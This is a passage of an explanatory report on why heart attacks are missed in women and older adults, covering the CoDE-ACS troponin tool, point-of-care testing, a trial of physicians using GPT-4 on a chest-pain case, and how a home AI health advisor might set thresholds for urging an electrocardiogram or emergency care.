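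The developers also tested it separately in 3,629 women and 6,657 men, as they report in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*. Nicholas Mills, one of the developers, told MDedge that it "performs identically in men and women" because it has learned the normal levels for each. He expects it to reduce missed heart attacks in younger people. Mills also worked on High-STEACS and helped lead the group behind the new definition, so much of this evidence comes from one research team.

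Their results from a US hospital population are less certain than they appear. Of 1,571 patients, 64 had a heart attack, and only one of those was rated low-probability, a sensitivity of 98.4%. The published confidence interval is 97.7% to 98.9%, which seems to have been calculated as if all 1,571 patients had heart attacks. With 64, it should run from about 92% to almost 100%. Splitting so few cases by age or diabetes would reveal very little. The score includes a patient's other illnesses, but that doesn't guarantee that the program is equally accurate for people with diabetes, especially those with no chest pain.

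CoDE-ACS also needs a troponin result, so it can't help a woman whose nurse suspects a stomach infection and never asks for the test. Its developers were planning a randomized trial when MDedge reported on it. The trial would need to measure treatment and outcomes, because High-STEACS showed that better diagnosis may not be enough to improve them.

Testing for troponin in the ambulance could give an earlier result, but troponin takes time to rise. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay* found that a portable test with separate thresholds for each sex detected 83.3% of heart attacks in women and 79.7% in men. A modified HEART score, which combines troponin with the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age and risk factors, detected 100% in women and 89.7% in men. The score detected all heart attacks in people aged 65 and over but only 80% in younger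 people, perhaps because it gives points for age.

### Doctors and nurses with AI help

Software can also advise the person making the decision. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman, both actors, describing the same case of chest pain. The physicians answered questions about the patient's care on their own, then again with help from GPT-4.

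| Patient in the video | Correct answers alone | Correct answers with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, so GPT-4 did not seem to add a bias against the Black woman. But with about 25 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a considerable difference. The trial randomized which patient each physician assessed, but every physician used GPT-4 for the second set of answers, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the case again. Because the patient's race and sex changed together, the result also can't show the effect of either one alone.

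The case also involved chest pain, which already makes doctors think of the heart. A harder test would use an actor who complains of tiredness and nausea and measure whether GPT-4's suggestions lead physicians to order an electrocardiogram.

There is less evidence on triage software. The evaluation Xi summarized gives only an average improvement for nurses using an AI tool. A tool could produce that improvement by helping with patients whose vital signs are plainly abnormal, yet do nothing for an older woman whose beta-blocker keeps her heart rate down. Hospitals that run such trials already record patients' age and sex, so they could break down missed emergencies by both with little extra work.

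### What an advisor at home can borrow

An AI advisor can't take blood for a troponin test, but it can use the same symptoms that prompt an electrocardiogram in a hospital. A fixed list of questions for older adults with nausea or unusual tiredness would then also cover confusion, weakness and arm pain.

The advisor shouldn't simply copy the hospital rule, because an electrocardiogram is far less of a burden for someone who is already in an emergency department. If a missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless visits, the advisor should send someone in when the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. If an electrocardiogram at triage is only a twentieth of the burden of a needless visit, the threshold for doing one is about 0.1%. Many people over 50 who feel weak at home will have a risk between these thresholds. The advisor could suggest that they get a same-day electrocardiogram at a clinic,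 where one is available. The woman who suddenly gets out of breath crossing a room needs emergency care, and an ambulance crew can often do the electrocardiogram on the way. A smartwatch can't replace this test, because it records the heart from too few angles to rule out a heart attack.

The advisor also has to tell the patient when to seek help again. It can tell her to call an ambulance if she faints, feels pressure in her chest or becomes breathless at rest, and give a time by which someone should examine her if nothing changes. This is more useful than "See a doctor if it gets worse", which leaves her to decide what counts as worse.

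A normal test result shouldn't end the questioning either. *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes Karen Humphrey, who went to a hospital at 47 with squeezing in her chest and pain down her arm. Doctors considered her troponin too low for a heart attack, but she insisted on more tests, and an angiogram showed a 90% blockage. When her pain later came back, doctors repeatedly sent her home because her troponin wasn't very high. She finally refused to leave, and had another heart attack while staff were monitoring her. If a patient tells an AI advisor that the hospital has already checked her heart, it should ask when she had the blood test and whether she has had symptoms since.
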